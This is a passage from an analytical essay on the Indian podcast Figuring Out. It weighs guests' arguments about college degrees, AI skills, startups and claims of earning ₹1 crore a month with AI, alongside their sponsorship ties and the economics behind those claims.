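*Figuring Out* also gave a college the chance to reply in FO496, where Arpit Agrawal, vice chairperson of JECRC University, argued that a degree is still worth getting, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. In Video Highlight's machine-made summary, *Degrees vs Skills Debate*, his strongest points are about access to jobs: medicine and law require a degree, employers in some foreign countries want one along with experience, and a company with 400,000 applications for 1,000 jobs will filter by qualification,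 whether or not that is fair. He also credits alumni and LinkedIn with 24% of his university's placements each year.

Mohan's account of recruiters supports Agrawal's point about filtering. It deserves some weight because Mohan criticizes the system, and that criticism would be easier to make if employers ignored credentials.

The summary puts the cost of a four-year degree at around ₹10 lakh, and says that about half of graduates earn around ₹5 lakh a year. Whether that is a good investment depends on what the student would earn otherwise. Take someone who could earn ₹20,000 a month without a degree, roughly the wage that factory workers were protesting for in the Free Press Journal article. Four years of study would cost them ₹10 lakh plus ₹9.6 lakh in lost wages. Ignoring pay rises and interest, they would recover the money in:

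| Starting salary after the degree | Years of work to recover the cost |
|---|---|
| ₹3 lakh | 33 |
| ₹5 lakh | 7½ |
| ₹10 lakh | 2½ |

A year of unemployment after graduation adds about one year to the middle case, while ending up in a ₹3 lakh job instead of a ₹5 lakh one adds 25 years. The median salary of a particular college's graduates therefore matters more to students than Limaye's unemployment rates. That median is not the same as the average or highest package the college advertises.

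Agrawal concedes that someone with a clear business plan may not need college. For a student without one, the alternative to a degree is often a low-paid job with few prospects, and Limaye's startup route is little help to that student.

### The schools' links to the show

Figuring Out's notes for *How to Think, Build & Grow a Startup* (2026) begin with a link to Mesa, which Shamani tells viewers to follow in his introduction. Later, he and his guest interrupt their discussion of the job market to invite job seekers to apply to their companies. The notes for FO508 link to upGrad School of Technology's scholarship test, which is also a way for the school to find applicants.

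Viewers of FO469 learn that Limaye co-founded Mesa, so his interest is clear, but it is unclear whether Mesa paid for the link. The notes for FO507, which appear alongside Raj Shamani's *Inside The IIT Race*, say that a sponsor, Urban Platter, "brought" the episode to listeners. The notes for FO469 and FO508 have no such wording. The links could be a courtesy to guests, since the notes for *What Makes Toppers Different, JEE vs NEET & Future of EdTech* (2025) also open with a link to an education company, Infinity Learn. But the notes for Agrawal's episode don't open with a link to JECRC, so not every education guest gets one.

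No public evidence shows that Shamani owns part of Mesa. Inc42's *Mesa School Raises INR 34 Cr To Open Startup-Focused B-School* lists Elevation Capital as the lead investor, then three named individuals and "others". Shamani invests in startups himself, so it would have been useful for the notes to rule out any payment or shareholding.

Limaye's views on startups are consistent. In siliconindia's *Elevation Capital, Others Bet $4 Mn On Mesa School Of Business*, Mesa's founders said that startups would create most of India's new aspirational jobs, and that this had inspired them to start the school. But the school offers a 12-month postgraduate programme, so the link directs viewers to another year of study, which conflicts with the claim that more study leads to more unemployment.

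Mohan's attack on the JEE helps his own school but is awkward for its parent company, upGrad, because upGrad now owns Unacademy, which sells exam coaching. According to Arora's *upGrad Acquires Unacademy*, upGrad completed the purchase in September 2026 for just over $200 million.

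## The skills and ways of earning the guests recommend

Most of the practical advice on the show is to learn AI before it takes the entry-level jobs, and preferably to start a business with it. It comes in five kinds:

| Advice | Who recommends it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to use AI tools | Vaibhav Sisinty (FO432) | One person can get far more done |
| Learn to direct AI agents | Sisinty, Varun Limaye (FO469) | Small companies need people who can do a bit of everything |
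| Start a small business | Sisinty, Limaye, and Sam Altman outside the podcast | Good first jobs are scarce, and building a product is now cheap |
| Build judgement and communication | Limaye | Products fail when nobody wants or notices them |
| Go deeper into one field | Vishwa Mohan (FO508) comes closest | Colleges teach outdated AI |

Figuring Out's notes for FO52, its 2022 episode with Srikanth Velamakanni, list questions about which skills would prepare people for the future and how they could use AI in their current jobs. The notes don't include his answers.

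Altman expects AI to upend jobs but thinks young workers can turn this into an opportunity by embracing entrepreneurship, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z*. At a conference called Internapalooza, he said he was glad he had rejected a Goldman Sachs internship in college and that AI now lets students build products without relying on a corporate career, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says Turning Down Goldman Sachs Internship Was A Difficult Call*. But Altman was at Stanford, where a student who turns down one bank will probably get other offers, while a student at a little-known Indian college may get only one. Altman also has a commercial interest, since every student who builds a product with AI is a potential OpenAI customer.

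### What Sisinty teaches

The fullest record of Sisinty's advice is Video Highlight's summary of FO432, from late 2025. It often doesn't distinguish him from Shamani, so some of the advice may be Shamani's.

He recommends ChatGPT for everyday tasks, Grok for finding out what people on X think, Gemini and Perplexity for research, and Claude for writing. For an important decision, he asks several models the same question and compares their reports, because any one of them may be biased. That's a good habit, though models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

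His "magic prompt formula" has four parts: the role the AI should play, the objective, the context and the data. In his example, an employee with no leave left wants a couple of days off. The employee asks the AI to act as an experienced email copywriter and convince the boss, and explains what the boss believes about being in the office. The context probably helps most, because a colleague writing the email would need the same information.

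For content work, including YouTube scripts, he gets a draft from Claude, asks for reasons it might fail, and has it rewritten. This costs almost nothing and will catch some weak scripts. But an AI model can find objections to a good script too, so the writer still has to know which ones to ignore.

Two of the demonstrations need more scepticism than they get in the summary. The first is of Crystal Knows, a browser extension that profiles people from sources such as LinkedIn, which viewers could use to prepare for a job interview. The speaker says it predicts how people behave with more than 99% accuracy, but no personality test comes close to that. In the second, Grok analyses 100 tweets about the stock market listing of Lenskart, an eyewear company, and finds 68% negative and 18% positive. The speaker treats this as a reason not to buy the shares, then moves on to proper research. A count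 of tweets measures how annoyed people are, which has little to do with whether the shares are overpriced.

### From a student project to a paying client

The business that FO432 covers in most detail is selling marketing help to small firms. The speaker's argument is that India's economy depends heavily on small and medium-sized companies, that many of them struggle to find customers, and that a student with AI tools can help. Demonstrations from different parts of the episode cover most of the steps:

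1. While still at college, the student picks a problem that small firms have, such as too few sales enquiries.
2. An AI agent visits a firm's website and collects its product pictures and details.
3. The student turns these into a brochure in Canva, a design tool, which the owner can send to customers on WhatsApp. Other demonstrations produce a discount poster for a vegetable chopper, a website, and a video advert with a housewife in her kitchen.
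4. The student uses the prompt formula to write a sales email offering AI consulting to similar firms.

Steps 1 to 3 are good advice even for someone who never wins a client, because a student with three real brochures has something to show an employer. The plan is weak on what comes after step 4. The hard part of running an agency is getting a shopkeeper to answer a stranger's email and then pay every month, but the summary gives no price, reply rate or example of a student who was paid by a firm.

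Sisinty has suggested other businesses to Shamani. Inshorts' *GrowthSchool founder suggests business ideas using AI tools* lists small digital products, a niche AI tool, and a service that uses AI to repurpose creators' videos. The last is close to what Shamani's own company, Figuring Out Media, does. It sells podcasting, production and help with YouTube channels to brands, according to Video Highlight. There is a market for such services, but a newcomer would be competing with firms that already have an audience and a reputation.

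### Prompts in 2025, agents in 2026

FO432 spends about 15 minutes on the prompt formula and six on agents inside ChatGPT. Sisinty's early-2026 episode spends nine minutes on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computer or a rented server, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It has no chapter on prompts. According to Figuring Out's notes, Sisinty also covers MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software, and explains why more people may need to become "builders instead of employees".

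The change is one of degree, since he was already using agents and building websites in 2025, but it alters what a viewer has to learn. Someone who runs an agent has to decide in advance what it may access, such as a client's email account or payment details, and find out afterwards what it did, whereas someone who writes a prompt can read the answer before deciding what to do with it.

The episode also promotes web hosting to builders. The chapter after the one on OpenClaw explains how to use the web host Hostinger, and the notes open with a code for 20% off its plans of a year or longer, including the kind of server people use to run agents.

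### Lessons for founders

Limaye puts less weight on tools. In Shamani's *How to Think, Build & Grow a Startup*, he says the first skill is choosing a problem that people care about, and claims, without giving a source, that 99% of failed startups failed because they chose the wrong problem. The second is making sure the company makes money on each unit it sells. If an AI app charges ₹500 a month and each customer uses ₹600 of computing, every new customer increases the loss.

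His third skill is launching within two weeks, because only customers can tell a founder whether the business will work. He thinks the most important skill is distribution, which means choosing a channel, message and tone that get the product noticed. He expects employees of small companies to need much the same skills, because they will sell, talk to customers and make AI agents every day. His advice is therefore also useful to people who don't want to start a company.

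Limaye's case for skipping the job is weaker. He tells the story of Frederick Terman, a Stanford professor who supposedly made his students promise not to take a job for five years after graduating, and whose first group included Bill Hewlett and David Packard. But Packard worked at General Electric for several years before he and Hewlett founded their company, and Limaye says General Electric was one of the employers Terman was frustrated to lose students to.

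Sowmay Jain, the guest on FO439, illustrates both the speed Limaye recommends and what speed leaves out. According to the newsletter AI Odyssey, Jain's team built the AI product Bhindi in ten days with tools such as Cursor, writing no code by hand. He raised $4 million within four months and says fundraising is "quite easy" for ambitious, obsessed founders.

Raising money was easier for Bhindi's founder than it would be for most viewers, because the investors had also backed his previous startup. Bhindi was free for months while the team collected feedback, and its YouTube channel gained 440,000 subscribers from four videos. A student could also spend ten days building a product, but few could go months without revenue or attract such a large audience.

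Money also matters for people who start with very little. The economist Abhijit Banerjee appeared on FO521 in June 2026. According to the episode notes on Apple Podcasts, a 17-year study in West Bengal found that one free cow made women 40% richer. The women became richer through self-employment, but they started with an asset they had been given.

### Can a viewer earn ₹1 crore a month?

The title of FO499, Sisinty's spring 2026 episode, includes the words "Earn ₹1 Crore/Month With AI". It doesn't specify whether this means revenue or profit. For someone selling services to small firms, ₹1 crore of revenue would take 100 clients paying ₹1 lakh a month or 1,000 paying ₹10,000. Here is what that might involve, with invented but fairly generous assumptions:

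| | 100 clients at ₹1 lakh | 1,000 clients at ₹10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per client each month | 20 | 5 |
| Full-time staff, at 160 hours each | 12 or 13 | 31 |
| New clients needed monthly if 10% leave | 10 | 100 |
| Firms to pitch to monthly if 2% say yes | 500 | 5,000 |

Either version is a proper company with employees and a sales team. A student with a laptop could not run it alone.

Competition from former employees is a bigger obstacle to this business than wages. An employee on ₹40,000 a month costs ₹250 an hour, while a client paying ₹10,000 for five hours pays ₹2,000 an hour. That markup makes the business attractive, but the employee can leave, offer the same client the same service for ₹3,000 a month, and still earn more than twice as much per hour as before. If the company matches that price, it needs about 3,300 clients to reach ₹1 crore.

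AI makes this worse by reducing the hours the work takes. If a tool cuts the work to ten minutes, one person could serve nearly 1,000 clients, but each client could also do it themselves in ten minutes. FO432 teaches students to sell this service, but it also gives small-business owners a lot of advice on making their own posters and brochures without buying it.

In FO432, the speaker argues that plumbers' earnings will fall if too many people take up the trade because AI can't do it. The same argument applies at least as strongly to AI marketing, which takes far less time to learn than plumbing.

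A decent reply, also from FO432, is that travel agents still exist years after most people began booking online, because some customers prefer to deal with a person. Some shopkeepers will likewise pay a student they trust rather than learn another app. This could support a modest local business for years, but not ₹1 crore a month for many people. If one in a thousand of the channel's 22 million subscribers reached that figure, their combined revenue would be around a tenth of the Indian technology industry's.

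For a rough comparison, Vaswani, an Indian online marketer, puts his best month's profit at ₹30–35 lakh, about a third of the figure in the title. He says it came from affiliate marketing, which means earning commissions for sending customers to other companies. He sells AI advice, so he has little reason to understate his earnings. One marketer's earnings don't establish an upper limit, and some agency owners surely do earn ₹1 crore a month. To show that ordinary viewers can, Sisinty would need to say how many people tried his method and what the typical one earned after costs.

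The second column of the table fits a business selling recorded courses much better than an agency. A teacher who sells a ₹10,000 course to 1,000 people a month also takes in ₹1 crore, and recorded lessons take no longer to deliver to 1,000 students than to ten.

### Skills that outlast the tools

The best evidence on whether faster building leads to more finished products comes from programmers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. That is still a lot of extra software, but most of the additional code never became a product people could use.

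The study supports Limaye's list more than it supports learning to build for its own sake. When code is easy to produce, the scarce skills are knowing what to make, checking that it works and getting people to use it. The study covered only coding, but the markets for brochures and video adverts probably have the same problem, since a shop needs only a limited number of posters.

Skill with a particular tool can lose its value quickly. In FO432, the speaker teaches the prompt formula, then about fifteen minutes later says he wants to stop writing prompts by hand and demonstrates a tool that turns a rough request into a full prompt.

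The thinking behind the formula should stay useful for longer. An agent, a freelancer and a new employee all need to know the goal, the situation and what information to use. Learning to explain a task and notice when the result is wrong is therefore more worthwhile than learning the interface of this year's software. Noticing errors also takes knowledge of the field, which is a reason to learn one properly. Spotting a bad tax calculation, for example, requires understanding accounting, whichever model produced it.

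Indian students most need to know whether employers pay more for any of these skills. The useful comparison would be between the pay of graduates from the same college and subject, with and without AI skills, a year after leaving. Salaries in job adverts for AI roles are a poor substitute, because those roles are often for experienced engineers who would be well paid anyway. The summary of FO432 has no Indian pay figures of either kind.

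### Who earns from the advice

FO432's notes link to a WhatsApp community for the prompts and tools in the episode. The early-2026 notes link to the same community as the Figuring Out AI Community, a name that suggests it belongs to the show, and FO499's notes promote it along with a playbook. Neither the FO432 notes nor the early-2026 ones list a price or an owner, which viewers ought to know before they join.

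The Apple Podcasts listing also has a playbook for FO516, an episode about the liquor business, so playbooks aren't limited to AI. In FO519, a handwriting coach offers a free workbook on his website. Businesses often use free downloads like these to find future customers, and FO432 suggests that students sell small firms the service of finding such customers.

Sisinty's company, GrowthSchool, sells training, so a viewer who decides AI skills are essential is a potential customer. However, the notes for FO432 and the early-2026 episode link to his social media accounts rather than to a course.

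It's a little unfair to object that anyone with a good method for getting rich with AI would earn more by keeping it secret than by selling lessons in it. A consultant has limited hours, so teaching can be more profitable even if the method works, and some students will happily pay for structure and feedback on material they could find free. Sellers can also say that results depend on the student's effort, but this defence is weaker. It's true of every course, and it lets the seller take credit for successes and blame students for failures. A seller can answer the objection properly by publishing what all the students earned, including those who gave up.
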